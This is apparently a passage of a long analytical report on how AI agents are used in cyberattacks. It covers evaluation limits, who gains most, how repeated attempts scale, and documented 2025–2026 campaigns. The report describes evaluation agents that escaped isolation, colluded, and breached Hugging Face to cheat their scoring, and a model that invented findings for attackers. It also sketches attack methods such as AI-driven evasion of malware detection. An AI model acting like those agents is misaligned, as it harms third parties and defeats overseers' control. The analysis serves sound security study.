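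Zorz lists further limits. AISI had turned off an important Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services too easily. Unlike most companies' networks, Zero Energy's was small and had no real users. But real networks aren't always harder to attack, because they also contain old machines and careless employees, which Zero Energy lacked.

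Some evidence suggests that active defence makes a large difference. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which agents attacked and defended at the same time. The defending agents fixed 54.3% of the flaws, while the attacking agents got in 28.3% of the time, but the defenders' advantage disappeared under realistic operational constraints. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, by Alias Robotics, a company that promotes its own defensive agents, reports that attackers succeeded between 0 and 55% of the time, depending on the configuration, when an automated defender changed the network's rules during the attack. These figures come from particular pairings of attacker and defender, and a stronger model on either side could change them. Sperisen and colleagues also point out that tests of attack alone leave out any help AI gives defenders.

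Solving an exercise also involves only part of what a crime requires. The player knows there is a way in, or at least has a clear goal and will know when he has reached it. In Zero Energy, the goal was to obtain the login data of one administrator account. A criminal would first have to choose the company and get onto its network, and after obtaining the login data he would still have to steal something valuable or threaten to destroy it. He would also want to keep the police from tracing him, which no player in these tests had to worry about.

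Other features of the tests make agents look weaker than they are. AISI expects that larger budgets, better software around the models or a person steering them would improve the Zero Energy results. The models can also succeed outside prepared exercises. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found a zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's makers, and so unfixed) in a widely used database program and wrote working code to exploit it. But AISI switched off the models' safeguards for Zero Energy, so a member of the public using the same models would probably encounter refusals.

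### Do beginners or experts gain more?

If an agent can complete an attack by itself, a beginner and an expert who give it the same instruction get the same result, and the beginner gains more because he started lower. The expert can gain more than the beginner only if his knowledge improves the agent's work. Suppose an agent alone succeeds in 60% of attacks of a certain difficulty, and that without it a beginner succeeds in none and an expert in 30%. The beginner gains 60 percentage points. The expert gains 30 if he leaves the agent alone, or 65 if his guidance raises its success rate to 95%.

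Expert guidance may still help. Nearly half of GPT-5's reports in the university contest were false, and an experienced tester would have quickly discarded many of them. An expert may also notice when an agent has spent hours on a hopeless approach. But as agents get better at checking their own work, this advantage should shrink on tasks they can already do and remain mainly on harder ones.

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and training, has published the largest comparison across skill levels. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes the competition, in which 120 teams with agents and 958 without them spent three days on 36 challenges. Teams with agents solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others overall, but at only 1.7 times the rate among the top 5% of teams, which suggests that agents increased the number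 of challenges solved more for weaker teams. The best teams gained most in speed, finishing challenges about four times as fast as comparable teams without agents. The weakest teams with agents were 12.5% slower than their counterparts and often got stuck in unproductive loops.

The advantage peaked at 3.89 times on challenges of medium difficulty. This fits the CSIS expectation that moderately skilled groups have the most to gain. However, Hack The Box didn't assign agents to teams at random, so teams that brought one may have been more skilled or determined than those that didn't. The contest also took place before the strongest models of 2026 appeared.

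Evidence from real attackers is harder to interpret. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by the security company CrowdStrike on four groups that used agents. Two of the groups broke into many organisations without the elaborate software that the other two had built around their models. CrowdStrike concludes that the main obstacle to larger campaigns is the budget for running models, not the engineering, and warns that low-skilled hackers are likely to become much more dangerous over the next 12 months.

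This warning is a forecast. CrowdStrike studied four groups that had come to its attention and didn't compare them with similar groups that lacked agents. It would also have been less likely to notice groups whose agents failed. Simple software doesn't prove that its users were unskilled, because a capable attacker may choose a simple tool that is good enough.

The most direct observation of a beginner using an agent comes from *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026), which followed one student with no hacking experience who used an agent on challenges from a national competition. Much of the evidence on experts consists of single successes. In July 2026, for example, one researcher used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. These cases don't show what the same people would have achieved without AI.

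RAND's first trial is the only one of these studies that randomly assigned AI access to people of different skill levels, but it used chatbots and included no top experts. No published trial appears to have done the same with agents. Such a trial would need tasks that experts usually fail without help, because they have little room to improve on easier ones. RAND's harder challenges no longer qualify, since an agent can solve them whoever is using it. The targets should also have defenders who respond, because an expert's sense of when to hold back to avoid detection may matter more against them than any help the expert could give an agent on an unmonitored network.

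## Can many agents working on one target produce a more sophisticated attack?

These tests mostly measured how often a single attempt succeeds, but an attacker who can pay for one attempt can often pay for hundreds against the same target. If enough mediocre attempts add up to one excellent attack, the choice between more attacks and better attacks is partly a false one, because attackers can turn extra labour into quality. The victim may never see the failed attempts. If a gang's agents fail a thousand times on a copy of a program in its own lab and then succeed once against a real company, the company sees a single, very skilled attack.

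### What repetition can and can't achieve

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the result of one attempt has no effect on the next. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

**chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, 100 attempts give about an 87% chance of at least one success. Such an agent looks useless in a test with one attempt per task, but an attacker who can run it 100 times will probably succeed.

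This calculation assumes that every target is equally hard, and an average success rate can hide large differences. Suppose the task is impossible for the model in 90% of cases, and the model has a 20% chance per attempt in the rest. The average is still 2%, but repetition now helps only with the targets that the model can manage:

| Attempts on one target | Success if every target has a 2% chance per attempt | Success if 90% of targets are impossible and the rest have a 20% chance |
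|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |

No number of attempts lifts the last column above 10%. Real tasks usually vary more gradually than this. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) makes the general point that on any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with more attempts, but the average over many problems improves much more slowly because some problems are extremely hard for the model. The paper tested this partly on mathematics problems.

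The limit matters less to an attacker who will accept any target. In the example, 100 attempts on one target have a 10% chance of success, while ten attempts on each of ten targets have a 61% chance of getting into at least one, if the difficulty of one target reveals nothing about the others. After ten failures, the chance that a target can be breached at all has dropped from 10% to about 1%, so a criminal should move on to another, but a saboteur who wants to hit one particular power station doesn't have that option.

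Tests of hacking agents show such limits. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a known flaw into a working attack. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of them, even over many attempts. In *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), seven of ten hard tasks remained unsolved even with larger budgets, and five of the eight successful runs stayed within the original limits of 20 minutes and $5. In *CyberBinGym* (2026), two agents spent an average of $54 and $30 per task on one class of flaw, more than on any other class, but neither completed an attack. That class had only six tasks, however.

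These limits apply to particular models. A task that one model cannot do at any level of spending may be possible, though difficult, for its successor.

### Longer attempts

An agent that starts over with each attempt loses what it learned from failing. In one long attempt, an agent can find its mistakes and build on partial progress, so its chance of success may rise as it goes on.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives the most direct evidence that a larger token budget can let models complete harder tasks. When AISI raised the limit twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the estimated length of task the best models could handle rose about sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model AISI tested finished the cyber range called The Last Ones on a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

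Larger token budgets bring diminishing returns, though. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with Irregular, found that on narrower tasks, as on the cyber ranges, each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount of success. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens therefore helps about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but takes 25 times as many additional tokens. About 8% of AISI's tasks required between 10 million and 50 million tokens to solve.

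Older models gained less from larger budgets. In a joint testing exercise from January 2026, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in a public hacking benchmark, but a larger budget barely improved its results. Such a result can mean that the model had reached its limit or, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, that the test's rules kept it from using the extra budget well. AISI's comparison of models under similar conditions suggests that the model itself matters a great deal, so large budgets help most when attackers already have a good model.

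### Why a cheap test of success matters

If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, it is of little use to someone who can't tell which one it was. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) showed this in ordinary programming. A model fixed 15.9% of a set of software faults with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it fixed 56%, because automatic tests could identify the solutions that worked. In areas without such tests, the usual ways of choosing among answers stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

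An unreliable test also limits what repeated attempts can achieve. Suppose 2% of attempts work, and the test passes those along with 2% of the failures. About half of the passing results are then false, however many attempts are made. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that weaker models produced more false passes on programming tasks. In many cases, a weak model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by a strong one.

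Hacking often provides a much better test, because code meant to take control of a machine either does so or doesn't. An agent investigating a break-in, by contrast, may never find out that its explanation is wrong. This may partly explain why, in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), extra spending raised success on an offensive benchmark but didn't meaningfully improve it on a defensive one.

The test also has to be safe for the attacker. He can attack his own copy of a product as often as he likes without alerting anyone, but on a live network each failure may expose him. Suppose each attempt on the network has a 2% chance of success and a 5% chance of getting him noticed and shut out, and that otherwise he can try again. His chance of ever getting in is 2/(2 + 5), or about 29%, even with unlimited attempts. Repetition therefore works better for finding unknown flaws in products that anyone can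 obtain than for trial and error on a monitored network.

### Searching for flaws that experts had missed

A Chinese-speaking espionage group used agents for this kind of search. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls the group GTG-10007 and places its members, two of them undergraduates, probably in Changsha. Their agents looked for flaws around the clock, even while the operators were away, and tested possible attacks on lab copies of the products. In one month, the group's work on devices that connect and protect company networks produced more than a dozen possible zero-days. A separate line of work found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and the group confirmed those flaws in its lab.

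CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the operation as the work of two undergraduates, which makes it sound more amateurish than it was. They belonged to a larger team, and one of them had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. The flaws they found were also only possible ones, and some suspected flaws turn out to be harmless. Still, the group did this without Anthropic's strongest models. The case suggests that a small team with some training can now run the continuous research that used to take many specialists. It is weaker evidence about what the team could have done without agents, or about whether the best human researchers could have found the same flaws.

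The attack on HAWK is better evidence that agents can produce more sophisticated attacks. HAWK is a method of producing digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is genuine, and it was designed to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that one researcher and a group of agents running Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that halves the effective length of HAWK's keys. This took about 60 hours and $100,000 in model costs. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems.

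The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Having more than one agent seems to have helped. One agent rejected the key idea as unworkable, a second found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. A single agent might have dropped the idea permanently or come back to it later, and it is hard to know which without a single-agent run on the same budget.

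Cryptography Engineering (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, notes that the attack required no fundamentally new mathematics. The agents combined well-known tools more thoroughly than people had. This is roughly what one would expect if large amounts of labour can substitute for brilliance on some problems, since people could have found the attack with existing tools but nobody had put enough effort into the right approach.

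The result was also easy to check. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack on the smallest version runs in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, so anyone with such a machine can test it. Anthropic's other result, a faster attack on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, is still far too slow to test by running it. Claude took a week to find it, and two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves it was correct. Agents can produce such results much faster than people can check them, which limits what an attacker gains from running more agents.

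### Agents that share what they find

In July 2026, AI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without a human attacker directing them. OpenAI was testing two of its models on ExploitGym with some of the usual safeguards switched off. It had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research.

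Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve and were looking for a way to cheat. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. The target was a working company rather than a test range, but the company shut the remaining agents out two days after the main attack began.

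Agents that share their progress can be much more likely to complete a multi-step attack than agents working separately. If an attack has five steps and an agent has a 20% chance of completing each, an agent working alone completes all five about once in 3,000 attempts. The chance that at least one of a hundred such agents succeeds is only 3%. But if ten agents work together, so that when one completes a step, all ten can start on the next, each step has an 89% chance of success and the whole attack has a 57% chance. The agents at Hugging Face worked in a similar way. One found exposed login details and posted them for the others, and later discovered a flaw that gave access to files. Another agent reproduced the discovery and passed it on, and hundreds joined in.

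One agent that could save its progress and try each step ten times would have the same 57% chance, but would usually take longer. In this simple model, the advantage comes from keeping partial successes, and additional agents mainly add speed. But METR thinks the group of agents at OpenAI reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that gave the others useful information but were likely to ruin their own task, and a lone agent can't learn from an experiment that ends its run.

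The agents also duplicated one another's work, overwrote shared files and ignored requests to wait. Their main aim was to find a general way to cheat the scoring, and they did not achieve it during the days that METR studied. METR could not tell how much of their coordination helped and how much distracted them. The records were far too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. The investigators warn that this may have made the collaboration look more impressive than it was.

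Sharing doesn't remove the limit on repetition either, because all the agents still stop at a necessary step if none of them can complete it. But a group can explore several routes at once and needs only one to work. OpenAI expects criminals and states to adopt such groups deliberately. Those groups would have an advantage over the agents in this incident, which had to invent their own means of communication and were pursuing a goal that Hugging Face's systems couldn't help them reach.

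### Who can afford it?

A search like the one that weakened HAWK is too expensive for an operation at RAND's OC2 level, which has a budget of up to $10,000. It is well within the $1 million budget at OC3, the level of well-known criminal groups. The $15 million ransom that Caesars paid in 2023 would cover 150 such searches.

Many useful runs cost far less. In AISI's study with Irregular, attempts of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, 700 attempts would cost about $7,000, and at the highest price they would cost less than $42,000. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran for days, mostly on an unreleased model, so a similar operation could cost much more. Investigating what such a group did can also be expensive. METR's investigation used about $400,000 worth of model credits.

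AISI points out that as prices fall, more people will be able to afford searches that now take large budgets. If prices halved every seven months, about as long as open-weight models took to catch up on The Last Ones, a $100,000 search would cost $10,000 after about two years and $1,000 after about four, which an amateur could afford. The real pace could be quite different, and criminals who run agents on stolen accounts don't have to wait for prices to fall. Something similar has already happened with easier tasks, such as RAND's challenges.

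In this way, attacks that only the best-funded groups could carry out can become available to attackers with less money, but the richest attackers will keep their lead. Someone with $1 million can always buy a hundred times as many attempts as someone with $10,000. That is between six and seven doublings of the budget. If each doubling adds about the same amount of success, the richer attacker keeps the same advantage whatever the price of an attempt, at least until the model reaches its limit. Wealthier groups may also get better models, or people who can judge results that are hard to test.

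Targets also change in the meantime. By the time a beginner can afford a search that cost $100,000 in 2026, software makers will have been able to run the same search and fix what it found. An amateur using the best methods from 2026 would then achieve much less than the first attacker to use them did if the target installs fixes promptly, but he might achieve just as much if it still runs the 2026 version of the software.

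## What have attackers used autonomous agents for so far?

By December 2026, spies, extortion gangs, card thieves and at least one political activist had used agents to break into real organisations. Outside observers see different parts of these campaigns. An AI developer can read an attacker's exchanges with its own models but sees little of what he does elsewhere. Security companies sometimes find an attacker's unsecured server, with his target lists and logs still on it. Investigators called in by a victim see the commands that reached the network but have to work out whether a person or a program wrote them. None of these observers can see what the same attacker would have achieved without AI.

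### The first campaign run mostly by an AI

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, was using Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The model did 80 to 90% of the work in this campaign.

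An operator entered a target, and the agents mapped its systems, looked for flaws and wrote code to exploit them. The agents needed a person's approval before attacking, using stolen passwords to move through the network or taking data out. In one example, the agents worked for one to four hours, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reading their findings and approving the attack. In another, the agents spent two to six hours going through a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to steal.

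The 80 to 90% figure measures effort, which is a poor measure of how much the outcome depended on the people. Those ten minutes could include a decision that determined whether the operation succeeded, and an experienced spy would probably decide better than a novice. The group had also built the software that divided each attack into small tasks and kept track of the results.

Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. If "a handful" means five, the group broke into about one target in six. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source programs. The victims included major technology companies and government agencies, but the group was well resourced and might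 have broken into some of them without Claude. Its clearest gain was that it could attack many targets at once with few people.

### Breaking into a hundred companies for $5,000

A year later, a much cheaper campaign reached far more victims. On 25 September 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker began using agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The hacker used Cairn, a free program that gives agents a starting point and a goal, and keeps a shared record of what they have found and what to try next.

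Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, could watch because the hacker had left Cairn's control panels open to anyone on the internet. His report, *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), describes more than 20 open panels that probably belonged to criminals. He attributes 14 of them, with over 1,100 attack projects, to one cluster of activity that matches this campaign. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) identified victims from the hacker's records, including the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins.

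By mid-October, the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into those of more than 100 companies. Fagerland estimated the bill for the models, apparently a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code, at about $5,000, according to Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters story. That works out as follows:

- success rate: 100 ÷ 1,200, or about 8%
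- cost per attempt: $5,000 ÷ 1,200, or about $4
- cost per breach: $5,000 ÷ 100, or about $50

If model fees were the only expense, the hacker could profit from breaking into any shop worth more than $50 to them. A successful intrusion typically took about 23 hours. If the failures took as long, the agents worked for about 27,600 hours in three weeks, or about 14 years of full-time work for one person. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a professional's, and agents may persist with hopeless ideas that a person would drop. Even so, it seems unlikely that anyone would pay people to do this.

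The attackers' return is much less certain than their cost. Reuters could not establish how much data the agents took. SharkNinja said that the hacked site was separate from its other systems and held only product support information, Deere had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive data, and the Cummins site belonged to an outside vendor. Fagerland thinks the attackers wanted lasting access to shops' payment systems, which they would use to make money later. Agents do the least to reduce the costs of that later step. The $5,000 also excludes the cost of servers and of assembling the target list, which contained busy shops that software had already confirmed were accepting orders.

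Some of the attacks were sophisticated. At one large company, the agents found no weakness in the main public application, so they searched related systems and found a control panel with a subtle flaw in how it handled data. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run commands on the server. Fagerland, who has almost three decades of experience, told Reuters that this was "not script kiddie stuff". A human criminal could have done the same, but probably wouldn't have spent that long on one target out of 1,200. The shops therefore faced both more attacks and more thorough ones, as one would expect when labour becomes cheap.

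### Wide campaigns against weak defences

Other campaigns reached many victims by looking for basic mistakes. Risky Bulletin's *AI-driven hacking campaign breaches 600+ Fortinet devices* describes a Russian-speaking criminal who, from January 2026, broke into more than 600 firewalls, devices that control what enters a network. The owners had left the management pages open to the internet, chosen weak passwords and not turned on a second login check, so he got in without using any software flaws. AI-written scripts helped him exploit his access once he was inside.

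Suspected spies have used Cairn in a similar way. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports findings from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In August and September 2026, one operator or a small team ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, including semiconductor suppliers, defence bodies and human rights groups. They broke into or took data from ten of them, often after typing little more than a web address and a one-line goal. At an American teachers' union, they gained access to more than a million member records. Unit 42 believes, with moderate confidence, that they were collecting intelligence for China.

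The higher success rate here, 10 out of 19 compared with 8% for the online shops, doesn't show that these agents were better, because their operators had a short list of targets and in at least one case had gathered passwords beforehand. The hacker of the online shops could tolerate 11 failures in every 12 attempts. The operators also seem to have switched to a stronger model when a cheaper one failed against a target. Unit 42 concludes that AI raised the volume and coverage of the attacks but not their complexity, since the agents relied on old flaws, weak passwords and badly configured services.

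The security company TrendAI reached almost the same conclusion about three attacks on Japanese organisations, which it reconstructed from servers the attackers had left exposed. The most automated attacker used a program called CyberStrikeAI, which divides the work among 44 agents. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that the agents tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan, but there is no count of how many they broke into.

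TrendAI's other two attackers relied less on AI but appear to have been at least as dangerous. One directed his own campaign and used a language model to speed up planning and programming. He entered a mapping server that still had its default password, then stole land records, passwords and emails. The other, an experienced operator, ran at least six campaigns in ten months and used AI only to write tools. TrendAI compares the agents to a larger workforce that is still "looking for unlocked doors".

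### Deeper intrusions

An intrusion is deep if the attackers get far inside an organisation and can do a lot there. That sometimes takes great skill, but a stolen administrator password can give the same control with hardly any skill. Depth alone is therefore weak evidence of sophistication, and it helps to look at how the attackers achieved it.

The most skilled work was a Russian espionage campaign that Anthropic describes in its September 2026 misuse report. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and considers its findings consistent with public reports that link the operators to Midnight Blizzard. The American and British governments attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service and blame it for the 2020 SolarWinds compromise, so these operators probably had a long record of difficult attacks before they had agents.

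The attackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly connected with Ukraine, its European partners and military drones. They took over the central account server of a North African government authority and copied more than 300,000 national identity records. To reach particular officials, they broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests' traffic. They stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it.

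Agents did much of the routine work, including running commands on victims' machines and sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. GTG-20006 also had agents check whether security products detected its malicious programs and, if so, modify them until they no longer did. This may have a more lasting effect, because detection normally forces spies to rewrite their programs, and agents reduce that work. Anthropic says attackers could outpace defenders this way "at least in theory", but it gives no figures on how long the modified programs stayed hidden.

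Criminals have also used agents both to search widely for ways in and to break deep into individual victims' systems. Anthropic attributes a series of thefts to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to publish it. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. In one break-in, the attackers used a developer's stolen key to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records.

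One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same attacker then copied login data for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. One deep intrusion can produce hundreds of victims but would appear only once in a count of break-ins. Agents are useful here because understanding and extracting the data used to take time for every customer.

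A third case, GTG-50029, concerns one French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their suppliers in the spring of 2026, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. With Claude's help, the activist developed and tested a way to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in the installation process of WordPress, the widely used website software. The exploit worked on at least four sites. From another system, the activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and then built a search engine that let anyone look up people connected with the political movement the activist opposed.

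Finding an undocumented flaw suggests more sophistication than trying default passwords, and it has happened in more than one attack. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that agents directed by Cairn exploited a zero-day in a medical imaging application after a day of failed attempts to break in. The group GTG-10007 also used agents to look for zero-days. But some unknown flaws are much harder to find than others, and one in a little-known application may have gone unnoticed only because no expert had looked for it.

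The table compares the main campaigns. "Breadth" means that agents let the attackers handle many targets, and "depth" means that they gained extensive access or used harder methods.

| Campaign | Targets | Breached | How far the attackers got | Breadth or depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | About 30 | A handful | Internal systems and databases | Breadth, with a few deep intrusions |
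| Online shops, from 25 September 2026 | More than 1,200 | More than 100 companies | Websites, some with control of the server; data theft unclear | Breadth |
| Espionage with Cairn, August and September 2026 | At least 19 | 10 | Administrator accounts at one company, a million records at a union | Mostly breadth |
| CyberStrikeAI, October 2026 | At least 19 | Unknown | Tests for weaknesses | Breadth |
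| GTG-20006, reported September 2026 | More than 20 | Email from at least 8, plus others | A government account server, email, drone designs | Mostly depth |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, reported September 2026 | No total | Several companies and many of their customers | Full control of some cloud systems | Both |
| GTG-50029, spring 2026 | 42 | At least 14 | Databases, a mailbox, passwords as users typed them | Both |

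The success rates in these cases aren't comparable as measures of skill, because some investigators count websites and others count organisations, and "breached" can mean anything from an entry point to the loss of a whole database. The deepest campaigns had far fewer targets than the attack on online shops. This may be because deep intrusions still take human attention, or simply because spies and activists care about particular victims, while a thief can target whichever shop is easiest.

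### What people still did

In all the campaigns that Anthropic studied, people kept the decisions that mattered most to them. They were heavily involved in choosing the targets, reviewing the results and turning stolen data into money. The rest of the work varied much more:

| Campaign | Operator's earlier skill | AI's share of the work | What people still did | Cost of the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
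| GTG-1002 | High | 80 to 90% | Chose targets, approved attacks and thefts | Unknown |
| Online shops | Unknown | Almost all | Wrote brief instructions and automated the supply of targets | About $5,000 |
| Espionage with Cairn | Unknown | Most, but no figure | Set goals, supplied some passwords, changed models | Unknown |
| CyberStrikeAI | Unknown | Most of the workflow | Unknown | Unknown |
| GTG-20006 | High | Much of it, but no figure | Chose each target, refined the agents' instructions | Unknown |
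| ShinyHunters affiliates | Mixed or unknown | Nearly all in one theft, less in others | Chose goals, extorted victims | Unknown; some victims paid through stolen accounts |
| GTG-50029 | Unknown | Much of it, but no figure | Chose political targets, published the data | Little, since he used stolen accounts |

The instructions for the attack on online shops set out the hacker's preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. By contrast, The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes affiliates of ransomware gangs who targeted an estimated 62 organisations with agents whose actions a person approved. This was much the same arrangement as GTG-1002's, even though models had improved a great deal since then. Criminals may want to check each step because a mistake can alert the victim or destroy the data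 they hope to sell.

An attack on British schools in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell an AI's work from a person's. An affiliate of the 3AM ransomware gang broke into one school's network and linked it to others so that he could reach them too. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, an investigation for the security company Bitdefender, Baciu infers the use of AI from the timing of the commands. When a command failed, the next version followed within 40 to 101 seconds, whether the attacker had changed one word or rewritten the whole command. A person would normally need longer for a complete rewrite. Several minutes usually passed between tasks.

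Baciu thinks a person chose each task and a model handled the failures. That is plausible, and small errors typical of language models support it. But Bitdefender never had access to the attacker's computer, so it can't rule out that a person was copying commands to and from a chatbot. The attack showed depth without novelty. Apart from the program that locks files, the attacker used mainly tools built into Windows and a few public ones. Linking the networks was fiddly because one wrong setting stops everything, but a model that keeps correcting its own errors can do it without much insight.

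More autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Several of the most serious break-ins in Anthropic's report came from operations where a person directed every step. Autonomy reduces the work of attacking another victim, but the damage depends on what the victim holds and what the attacker wants to do with it. An agent that breaks into a product support site without any help does less harm than one that needs constant supervision but reaches an airline's passenger records.

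Agents also save time within a single attack. In *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, Cruz, Bareil and colleagues (2026) investigated an attacker who used autonomous agents to breach a company's network in hours. Speed can make an attacker more effective against a given defence without giving him any new technique. If security staff take a day to respond to an alarm, for example, an attack may succeed because it takes an afternoon instead of a week.

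### Do sophisticated attacks still require sophisticated attackers?

Anthropic concludes from its cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It argues that AI has largely removed the advantage in labour and tools that states had over individuals. The French-speaking activist, the ShinyHunters affiliates and the Russian spies each attacked many victims in ways that Anthropic judges would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic therefore believes that criminals and states now differ mainly in their intentions.

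A case supports the headline only if an unsophisticated attacker carried out a sophisticated attack. Neither of the two state campaigns meets that condition, because GTG-1002 was a professional group with ample resources and GTG-20006 probably belongs to one of the most accomplished espionage organisations in the world. Their use of agents shows that experts find agents worthwhile, which matters for the question of who gains most, but it can't show that attackers no longer need expertise.

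The ShinyHunters affiliates are harder to judge. The collective had a history of large thefts, and Anthropic calls some of these attackers "advanced". But Anthropic also found that operators often didn't understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the AI. One exposed the address of his own server and the keys to his messaging accounts. This doesn't prove he was a poor hacker, since hiding from the police and breaking into networks are different skills. But an attacker who relies on a model to explain what he has found probably couldn't have done the same work alone, at least not as fast.

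The activist is the best evidence for Anthropic's claim. He worked alone, got into a third of his targets and used a flaw that nobody had documented. Anthropic says the case shows AI turning low-level activists into something like a professional espionage group, but it offers no evidence of what he could do before. He built a program to find exposed AI accounts and a system for switching between them, so he may already have been a competent programmer. If so, the case shows that an agent can greatly help an experienced developer learn to hack, but not that it can do the same for a novice.

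Anyone can write a hundred characters of instructions, but the hacker of the online shops also ran 14 control panels and fed them targets automatically. That takes some engineering skill, and again the records don't show whether it came from the hacker or an agent.

The attacks may also have been less sophisticated than the headline suggests, and many of the victims were easy targets. In its own report, Anthropic lists stolen passwords, unpatched devices, exposed services and phishing, and acknowledges that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, likewise found that agents in several campaigns used standard tools and left recognisable traces.

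The activist and some of the ShinyHunters affiliates may have come close to OC3 on RAND's scale, the level of well-known criminal groups. None of the criminal cases resembles an OC4 operation, such as sabotaging an energy or water facility. In the closest case, ShinyHunters affiliates said they could remotely control the charging current of electric car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but Anthropic reports this only as their claim.

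Anthropic's evidence therefore doesn't support its further suggestion that criminals now have the capabilities of states. Its own description of GTG-20006, a Russian group, suggests that they don't. The group combined tools for computers and phones, access to hotel networks and intelligence about individual officials to reach people it had chosen in advance, whereas the criminals mostly took what they could find.

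One criminal in the report did pursue a hard target, an unreleased Claude model. The Russian-speaking actor GTG-50020, who had previously stolen data from hotel booking and financial companies, tricked an AI company's testing system into revealing its keys. He then tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days. His real goal was access to the Claude model, but he tried more than a dozen ways of getting it and all of them failed. This is a single case, described by the company whose model he was after, but it suggests that an experienced criminal with agents can quickly attack companies across an industry and still fail to reach his main target.

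Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases, so they can't show how common such attacks are or what a typical criminal gets from an agent. One well-documented exception would still be enough to refute the view that only experts can carry out a certain kind of attack, but the best candidate is missing the crucial fact of how skilled the attacker was beforehand.

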